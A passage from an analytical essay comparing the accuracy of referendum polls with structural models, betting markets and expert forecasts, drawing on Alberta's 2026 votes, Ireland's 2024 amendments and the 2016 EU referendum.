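| Abacus Data | | | 72.7% | 73.9% |
| Mainstreet | | | | 65.6% |

Six companies polled more than once. The final poll was closer to the result than the first for Angus Reid, Ipsos and Abacus, further away for Leger and Pollara, and equally close for Research Co. Most of the movement in the overall average came from changes in which companies were polling. Without Angus Reid and Mainstreet, the average was 76.0% from May to early July, 75.5% in August, 75.4% in September and 76.0% at the end.

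Leger's headlines made opinion look less steady than it was. Its *Alberta Referendum* (2026) reported that support for staying in Canada rose from 65% in August to 70% in early October, while the undecided share fell from 10% to 7%. Among decided respondents, support rose by 2 points, well within sampling error.

Averaging the latest poll from each of the eight companies that had asked the question by 9 October gives a forecast of 74.4%, half a point too low. Adding the polls from the last ten days lowers the forecast to 73.7%, 1.3 points too low. The late polls made the forecast slightly worse, mainly because they included Mainstreet's only poll.

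The final polls differed by much more than chance would explain. With samples of about 1,000, sampling error would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, but the actual figure was 5.2. Five of the seven polls were within 3 points of the result, so Fournier (2026) concluded in *Alberta Voters Choose Canada* that most pollsters got it right. The other two, by Angus Reid and Mainstreet, were both about 9 points too low. In Scotland in 2014, the final polls were within a point of each other, but all were almost 3 points out. When polls disagree widely, some must be wrong, but their average may still be more accurate than the average of polls that agree.

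Before the vote, Grenier thought that Angus Reid and Mainstreet might be more accurate, because pollsters had often struggled to measure support for right-wing parties in Alberta. This argument from past errors was reasonable, but its conclusion was wrong. Past errors also misled Fisher and Renwick in 2016, when they added a gain for the status quo to their forecasts.

### Nine other questions on the same day

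Pollara's October poll had Yes ahead on eight of the nine other questions, but only five passed. It overstated Yes every time, by an average of 8.6 points. Five of the errors were above 7 points, the rough 95% margin implied by the 34 close referendums in Fisher and Renwick's list. The margin for a single poll should be slightly wider than for an average of several, but not wide enough to cover errors of 9 to 13 points.

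The later polls were still more accurate than the earlier ones. Research Co.'s August poll overstated Yes by 13.3 points on average, and Pollara's later poll had a smaller error on eight of the nine questions. Part of the improvement may come from house effects, since the companies differ. On the three questions that Angus Reid also asked in September, the average error fell from 12.3 points in August to 10.6 in September and 8.5 in October.

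A politically unbalanced sample is unlikely to explain these errors. Places that favoured separation also tended to vote Yes on the other questions. In Rimbey-Rocky Mountain House-Sundre, a rural district, 51% chose the separation process and 79% voted for more control over immigration. In Edmonton-Strathcona, a city district, the figures were 9% and 28%. A sample with too many people who favoured Yes on those questions should therefore have overstated support for the separation process too. Pollara's October poll slightly understated it, since its figure for staying in Canada was a point too high.

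Turnout cannot explain much either. The question with the fewest valid votes still had 99% as many as the separation question, so nearly the same people answered all ten. Polls of all adults include people who later don't vote, but this would explain Pollara's figure on the 12-month wait for social support only if more than 90% of those who cast no valid vote favoured the proposal.

The wording of the polls may have mattered a little. Pollara shortened some questions, leaving out, for example, an assurance that citizens and permanent residents would keep their access to social support. But Research Co. used the ballot's wording and had larger errors in August.

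Undecided voters could account for the errors on the four constitutional questions (the Senate, judges, provincial law and federal programmes). Between 11% and 22% of Pollara's respondents were undecided on these questions. If between three quarters and nine tenths of them voted No, and everyone else voted as they had told Pollara, the poll would match the results. This fits the idea that undecided voters choose the status quo, though nobody has traced how these respondents voted.

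The same explanation does not account for Pollara's errors on the five questions about immigration and voter identification. Only 5% or 6% of respondents were unsure, and even if all of them had voted No, Pollara's figures would still have been 5 to 10 points too high. Some people who told pollsters they supported these measures must have voted against them, unless No voters avoided the poll for reasons that had little to do with their views on separation.

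Polls had already shown less support for all nine proposals in October than in July. In July, 76% of Alberta respondents to a national Leger survey supported requiring proof of citizenship to vote, compared with 65% in Pollara's October poll. Support for giving provincial law priority fell from 62% to 43%. However, the two polls were by different companies, and the Alberta part of a national survey is usually small.

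One possible reason is that people liked the policies in principle but came to see the vote as a judgment on the provincial government, which had proposed all nine. *Forecasting Referendums* (Quinlan, Lewis-Beck and Qvortrup, 2025) describes research on voters who use referendums to show how satisfied they are with the government. In July, 69% of people across Canada, including 78% in Quebec, supported giving Alberta more control over immigration, so the idea appealed to people of many political views. The sharp divide between Edmonton and rural Alberta in the vote suggests that party loyalties had become more important by October. This would resemble Ireland's 1986 divorce referendum, in which many people supported divorce in principle but voted against the amendment. This explanation remains a guess without a survey of the same Albertans before and after the vote.

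Many people had probably given the nine questions little thought when pollsters first asked about them. As late as September, Ipsos found that 76% of Albertans knew there would be several questions and 62% planned to answer all ten, according to Global News' *As referendum looms, 70% of Albertans want province to remain in Canada* (2026). The other quarter or so were unaware or unsure that they would be voting on anything besides separation.

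### Ireland, March 2024

Polls a week before Ireland's two referendums indicated that the family and care amendments would both pass. Both lost so heavily that Quinlan and colleagues call them the most significant rejections in Irish referendum history. The care amendment won 26% of the vote, so any poll that showed it passing overestimated its support by at least 24 points. RED C's poll in the first days of March put support for the family amendment at 61%, which was 29 points too high.

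Grenier argued that the Alberta polls, which gave one side a lead of 32 to 56 points, could not be wrong about the winner. With staying in Canada at 73.5%, an error of 24 points would have been enough for it to lose, and RED C's figure for the family amendment was off by more than that only days before the vote. Grenier was right to be confident, but a better reason for confidence was that separation was a familiar issue on which several companies had found almost no change in opinion since May. A lead of the same size on a question few people had thought about would have been much less secure.

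Yes fell to 49% in RED C's last three days of interviews. The 95% margin of error on that change is about 7 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain all of it. Those interviews contained a great deal of new information and would have led a forecaster to stop expecting a comfortable Yes victory, but they still suggested a close contest rather than a defeat by more than two to one.

If the pre-vote polls had the same 9-point error as the exit poll, that error would account for about a third of the 29-point miss and about half of the 17-point miss. The rest would have come from people changing their minds after the polls and from differences between voters and those who stayed at home.

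Agreement among the parties would have been a poor guide to Ireland's 2024 referendums. Quinlan and colleagues argue that broad support in parliament should help a proposal because it makes the issue seem less divisive, gives voters consistent advice and provides more money and people for the campaign. All the main Irish parties backed both amendments in 2024. The family amendment looked like what Kellner called a consensus referendum, yet it had one of the largest late falls in support on record. When parties agree, people who dislike a proposal may hear few arguments against it until late in the campaign, which could make early support look firmer than it is.

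### Bans on late polls

Italy and Chile prohibit the publication of polls in the last 15 days before a vote, and Swiss polling companies publish none in the last ten. Parties can still pay for private polls during these periods.

A ten-day ban on publishing polls would have made little difference to forecasts of Alberta's separation vote, since the average on 9 October was already half a point from the result. In Ireland it would have hidden the fall from 61% to 49%. A ban harms forecasts most when opinion is changing quickly, and the polls published before it may not show that the change has begun.

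In the random-walk example with daily steps of 0.3 points, opinion typically changes by 1.2 points in 15 days, which adds little uncertainty to a forecast that already allows 2 points for shared error. But the example assumes fairly settled opinion, and the Irish fall was about ten times as large in a few days. A forecaster working under a ban should therefore widen the interval by much more if the issue is new to voters or support has already begun to fall.

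SRG's last poll before Switzerland's November 2025 vote on compulsory national service put support 16 points above the result. Without later polls, nobody can say how much of that gap came from further changes of mind after the poll and how much was already an error in it. Extending the fall in support between SRG's two polls would have given a very good forecast, but Wiśniowski and colleagues' model did much the same with the 2015 polls on the EU referendum and put Leave 15 points too low.

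### What might separate the cases

The polling error in Alberta's separation vote was small from the start. On most of the other Alberta questions, the error fell considerably as the vote approached. The average fell from 10.7 to 5.5 points for the four constitutional questions and from 15.4 to 11.2 points for the five on immigration and voter identification. On limiting public services by immigration status, the error stayed at 12 to 14 points throughout. In the Irish and Swiss votes, the error fell steeply but was still very large in the last polls.

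Low turnout may have contributed to the Irish errors, but it cannot explain the differences among the Alberta questions, since turnout was almost the same for all ten. A longer campaign did not make the polls more accurate either. Alberta's premier announced nine of the questions in February and the separation question only in May, yet the polls were no more accurate on the nine. Bans on publishing polls shortbefore a vote do not explain the differences in accuracy, because Canadian companies published polls until the day before the vote and still had large errors on most questions.

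The share of undecided voters is also an unreliable sign of how large a poll's error will be. In Pollara's October poll, it was highest on the constitutional questions, yet the errors were largest on immigration and voter identification, where hardly anyone was unsure. People can answer a pollster without having a settled opinion. Forecasters should therefore consider how long voters have been thinking about the issue, as well as how many say they are undecided.

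Voters' familiarity with the issue is the explanation that best fits these cases. Albertans had argued about separation for years, but many had not noticed the other questions by September. Most Irish voters said a month before the vote that they knew hardly anything about the amendments. This is consistent with LeDuc's account of why some campaigns are more volatile. However, it is easy to call an issue familiar after seeing that opinion did not move, and voters also knew a good deal about immigration before the Alberta campaign. A fair test would rate familiarity before each vote, by asking people what they knew about the subject and how often they had discussed it, and then compare the ratings with the polling errors.

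These cases could not settle the matter even with such ratings. The ten Alberta questions share an electorate, a campaign and several polling companies, so they are much closer to one observation than to ten. Including Ireland and Switzerland, there are only three separate voting days. On each of those days, the last polls were closer to the result than the earliest ones for most ballots, but that would happen about one time in eight even if late polls had no real advantage.

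## How polls compare with markets, experts and models that use no polls

Polling errors justify ignoring polls only if another method forecasts better. Forecasters can also use economic and political facts, betting odds, expert judgment, or surveys that ask voters who they think will win. Several of these have good records in elections, but few people have tested them on referendums.

### A model of Irish referendums

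Quinlan and colleagues gave the Irish polling miss of 2024 as one reason to look for a forecast that needs no polls. They built a structural model, which predicts a vote from political and economic facts, and fitted it to 42 Irish referendums from 1968 to 2024. It adds up six terms and a constant:

Yes share = 28.0 + 2.9 × growth + 0.63 × party + 9.6 × opposition support − 19.0 × electoral reform + 21.3 × 1970s + 27.0 × Good Friday

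Growth is the economy's quarterly percentage growth two quarters before the vote. Party is the main governing party's percentage at the last general election. The other four variables are each 1 if a condition holds and 0 if not: at least one opposition party backs the proposal, the proposal changes electoral rules, the vote took place in the 1970s, or the vote was the 1998 referendum on the Good Friday peace agreement for Northern Ireland.

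With growth of 1%, a governing party on 35% and some opposition support, the model predicts a Yes vote of about 63%. Without opposition support, it predicts 53%. If the proposal has opposition support but concerns electoral reform, it predicts 44%.

Quinlan and colleagues tested the model in three ways. The last column shows how often a forecaster would have been right by always predicting Yes.

| Test | Votes | Mean absolute error | Right winner | Always Yes |
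|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to every vote | 42 | 8.9 points | 86% | 71% |
| Each vote left out in turn | 42 | 9.4 points | 79% | 71% |
| Fitted only to earlier votes | 31, from 1992 | 11.1 points | 68% | 71% |

Only the last test resembles real forecasting. Quinlan and colleagues point out that the model's 68% accuracy is 18 points better than guessing, but a coin toss is too easy a benchmark when most Irish proposals pass. They report that 31 of the 42 proposals passed (74%), although the list in their supplement shows 30. Of the 31 proposals since 1992, 22 have passed, so a forecaster who always predicted Yes would have been right 22 times, while the model was right 21 times.

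The model did better at forecasting the Yes share. For votes since 1992, forecasting each result as the average Yes share of all earlier referendums gives a mean error of about 13 points, compared with 11 for the model. One forecast that missed by 57.6 points accounts for nearly 2 of the model's 11 points.

Some of the variables also depend on hindsight, since nobody in 1972 could have known that the decade would be unusually favourable to constitutional change. The electoral reform category includes the 1972 vote on lowering the voting age but not the 1984 vote on letting some non-citizens vote in general elections, which passed with 75%. Including the 1984 vote would have weakened the estimated penalty for such reforms.

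The Good Friday term applies to only one referendum, so it removes the model's error on that vote. Without it, the model would have missed by 27 points. The largest error reported for the second test is 24.2 points, so the test seems to exclude the Good Friday vote or count it as a perfect forecast.

### What the comparison with polls measured

For 21 of the referendums, Quinlan and colleagues also had polls from one to two months before the vote. Their article gives the polls' mean absolute errors as 13.3 points with undecided people included and 14.2 with them excluded, and compares these with the model's errors. According to the supplement, however, 13.3 and 14.2 are root mean square errors, a harsher measure. The like-for-like figures are closer together:

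| Forecast of the same 21 votes | Mean absolute error | Root mean square error | Right winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polls, including undecided | 10.2 points | 13.3 points | 62% |
| Polls, excluding undecided | 11.4 points | 14.2 points | 62% |
| Structural model | 8.1 points | 11.2 points | 72% |

The model's advantage is therefore 2 or 3 points, and it correctly predicted the winner in two more of the 21 votes. All three forecasts were fitted to the results they were predicting, and the model used four variables while each poll forecast used one. The model's root mean square error is still lower after adjusting for the number of variables, but this does not adjust for choosing the variables after the results were known. No test has compared the model with polls by fitting both only to earlier votes.

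The poll figures are not the errors of the polls as published, either. Quinlan and colleagues fitted a line to them, much as in the timeline method for elections. With undecided people excluded, it is

Yes share = 24.1 + 0.49 × poll

A poll at 70% therefore becomes a forecast of 58%. Fitting the line makes the polls look more accurate, because it corrects with hindsight for the polls overstating Yes. They averaged 66.3%, while the line implies an average result of 56.7%, so they were almost 10 points too high on average.

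At least one of the poll figures must be wrong. The lowest Yes share is 29.0% with undecided people included but 16.5% without them, and removing undecided people cannot lower a Yes share. The 10.2-point error is probably the more reliable of the two.

The comparison is decent evidence that Irish polls are a poor guide a month or two before the vote, but it is not evidence against final polls. Quinlan and colleagues consider forecasts from final polls too late to be of much use, "perhaps even bordering on the trivial". That objection is fair for a campaign deciding where to spend its money, but not for someone who wants the most accurate forecast on the eve of the vote.

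### The combined forecast of 2016

For the EU referendum, we can compare polls with several other kinds of forecast made on the same dates. From April 2016, Stephen Fisher and Rosalind Shorrocks collected every usable forecast they knew of, averaged those of each type, and then averaged those averages. On the eve of the referendum, their *Final combined EU Referendum forecast* (2016) put Remain at 53.3% of the vote, with a 66.5% chance of winning.

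The table shows the forecast share for Remain, which won 48.1%. The last column averages the errors of all 11 forecasts that Fisher and Shorrocks published.

| Source | 20 April | 24 May | 18 June | 22 June | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | 51.4% | 53.7% | 48.5% | 50.6% | 3.1 points |
| Models without polls | 52.0% | 51.8% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 5.1 points |
| Betting markets | 53.9% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 53.5% | 5.6 points |
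| Models based on polls | 54.0% | 55.8% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 5.7 points |
| Volunteer forecasters | 54.6% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 54.0% | 6.2 points |
| Experts | 56.0% | 56.0% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 7.6 points |
| Combined forecast | 53.6% | 54.3% | 52.6% | 53.3% | 5.5 points |

The polls were closest on eight of the 11 dates, and the models without polls were closest on the other three, all in April and May. In those months, this category seems to have contained only one model, by Matt Qvortrup, who was also on the team behind the Irish model. Qvortrup's model used growth, inflation and the government's time in office, and its figure of about 52% was nearly as good as the polls' average at the time. The category's figure jumped to 55.6% in June because Fisher and Shorrocks added other models. Some of these multiplied each party's past vote by the share of its supporters likely to back Remain, and those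 shares presumably came from polls.

Betting markets put Remain higher than the polls did on every date, by an average of 2.4 points. Bettors followed the polls, since Remain fell by about 1.5 points in both between 8 and 14 June, but they seem to have added an allowance for a late return to the status quo. That allowance made the forecast worse, as it did in Fisher and Renwick's model.

Estimates of Remain's chance of winning, made on the eve of the referendum, are harder to compare. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcome, gave Remain 73.4%, and bookmakers' odds implied 76.7%. The polls' figure of 55.6% was only the proportion of recent polls with Remain ahead. Voters' own expectations gave 55.2%, which looks better than the markets' figure, but the calculation described in Elections Etc's *Combined Forecast method* (2016) pulls it towards 50% by adding half of the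 voters who don't know to the percentage who expect Remain to win. For example, if 45% expect Remain to win, 30% expect Leave to win and 25% don't know, Remain gets 57.5%. Leaving out the "don't knows", as Fisher and Shorrocks did until June, gives 60%.

### Experts who had seen the same polls

The expert figures came partly from a Political Studies Association survey, which received 596 replies from academics, journalists, pollsters and others between 24 May and 2 June. *Expert Predictions of the 2016 EU referendum* (Jennings and Fisher, 2016) reports that 87% of respondents, and 97% of the journalists, expected Remain to win, while 5% of respondents expected Leave to win. The average forecast was 55% to 45% for Remain, and the average among the 13 pollsters who replied was one point further from the result.

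The experts were more cautious when asked for a probability. On average they gave Leave a 38% chance, while the betting markets gave it 26% or less. A forecast of 55% for Remain is consistent with a 38% chance of Leave winning only if the forecast's typical error is about 16 points, far larger than the errors of most referendum polls. The experts probably did not derive one answer from the other. Their probability was sensible, but their forecast of the vote share was less accurate than the polls.

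Jennings and Fisher warned before the vote that agreement among experts might be groupthink, and that polls could influence the other forecasts. The survey of experts closed three weeks before the vote, so their error on the eve partly reflects old information. But the experts were also further from the result than the polls were in April and May.

### Why averaging did not help

Combining forecasts works when their errors partly cancel. If one source is 4 points too high and another is 2 points too low, their average is 1 point too high, while the size of their individual errors averages 3 points. If the second source is instead 2 points too high, the average forecast is also off by 3 points, so combining them gives no improvement over the average individual error.

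This happened in 2016, when every source in the table overstated Remain on all 11 dates. On the eve of the vote, the seven forecasts of Remain's share were 2.5 to 7.5 points too high. Because they all erred in the same direction, averaging them cancelled none of the error, and their average was 5.2 points too high. Combining the polls with the other sources gave an error more than twice that of the polls alone.

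The sources were also much less independent than one might expect from their number. The poll-based models used the same polls that bettors and experts had read. Modellers, bettors and experts also all knew that the status quo usually gains late. Fisher, Kenny and Shorrocks (2019), in *Fourth combined forecast for the 2019 general election*, later admitted that the combined forecasts for the referendum and the 2017 election "did not work out well".

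Averaging forecasts can reduce error more when their sources differ more. *Predicting elections* (2018) reports that averaging in a forecast based on political and economic conditions cut the error of election polls by 19% and that of experts by 24%. It also quotes the American forecaster Nate Silver, who noticed that in the 2016 referendum, the 2016 US election and the 2017 French election, the polls erred in the opposite direction from the one experts or betting markets had expected. Three prominent votes are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest caution about adjusting polls to fit what most commentators expect.

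### Betting markets on the night

Betting odds moved further towards Remain on the day of the vote, with little justification. Reason (2016) reports that odds on the betting exchange Betfair implied an 88% chance of a Remain win shortly before voting ended. Just after it ended, YouGov published its survey from that day, which had Remain on 51.6%. Soon afterwards the bookmaker Ladbrokes was offering 12 to 1 against Leave, which implies that Leave had about an 8% chance of winning.

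PoliticalBetting's *Remember this from June 23/24 2016* (2018) recalls that many people gave YouGov's survey the same credibility as the exit polls that had been right at the previous three general elections. But YouGov had only gone back to earlier respondents, so the survey was not an exit poll. If the best estimate of Leave's vote share is 48.4%, a 10% chance of winning implies a typical error of only 1.3 points. With the 3.4-point error of the final polls in the 34 close referendums, Leave's chance would be about 32%.

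Auld and Linton (2017), in *The behaviour of betting and currency markets*, studied how prices changed as 382 areas announced their results. They started with a published forecast for nearly every area and updated the forecasts for the remaining areas as each result came in. The correlation between areas' forecast errors is important because a national polling error should appear almost everywhere. They estimated this correlation at 0.288, using general elections.

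By 1:17 a.m., ten areas had reported, and Leave was on average 3.2 points above expectation. If the areas are equally uncertain, the expected surprise in an area yet to report is

expected surprise = 3.2 × 10ρ / (1 + 9ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. With ρ at 0.288, this is 2.6 points, enough to turn an expected 48.4% into a narrow Leave victory. With ρ at 0.01, it is 0.3 points, and Remain still looks likely to win. Auld found that a correlation between zero and 0.01 was needed to explain prices that night, as if a surprise in one area said almost nothing about the others.

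Auld and Linton's main model gave Leave a 95% chance at 1:44 a.m. and 99% at 2:03. The BBC called the result at 4:40. In the 2017 paper, Betfair reacted over an hour faster than the currency market, but in Auld's later account, which draws on a published correction, both lagged about three hours behind the results. Thin trading probably doesn't explain the delay, since people traded £51 million on Betfair that night.

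Auld and Linton built their model after the event, but it reached 95% by 2:05 even with a correlation of only 0.18. The delay shows bettors were slow to give up a strong belief even when actual votes contradicted it. That makes it more plausible that they had also given too little weight to the close polls before the vote.

### When polls do better

Fisher (2017), in *Election Forecasting*, judged that the polls "were best indicators" in the 2016 EU referendum. They were closer to the result than betting markets and experts from nine weeks before the vote to the last day. Their advantage over the betting markets grew only slightly, from 2.5 points in April to 2.9 on the eve of the vote. But this is only one vote, and most of the other forecasts favoured Remain more than the polls did. If there had been a late swing to Remain, those forecasts would have looked more accurate.

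Final polls tend to be more accurate when there are more of them. Fisher found that polls from the last ten days of national referendums missed by 6.7 points on average. The average error was 4.5 points in referendums with at least three such polls, and 2.8 points in the 15 with five or more. These errors are all well below the Irish model's 11.1 points, although they cover different votes. In three Irish referendums on Fisher's list of close contests (divorce in 1995, abortion in 2002 and the Lisbon Treaty in 2008), the final polls missed by 2.4 to 3.5 points. Final polls can be much less accurate when voters know little about a proposal, as in the Irish votes of 2011 and 2024.

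A forecaster who has both polls and a structural model could weight each by its typical error. The Irish model's typical error is about 12 points. If its errors were independent of the polls' errors, the model would get more than half the weight when combined with Irish polls from one to two months before the vote, which had typical errors of 13 or 14 points even after fitting. It would get about 7% when combined with final polls that have a typical error of 3.4 points. For an obscure proposal with only one or two late polls, the right weight is somewhere in between, and nobody has yet tested the two kinds of forecast together on such votes.
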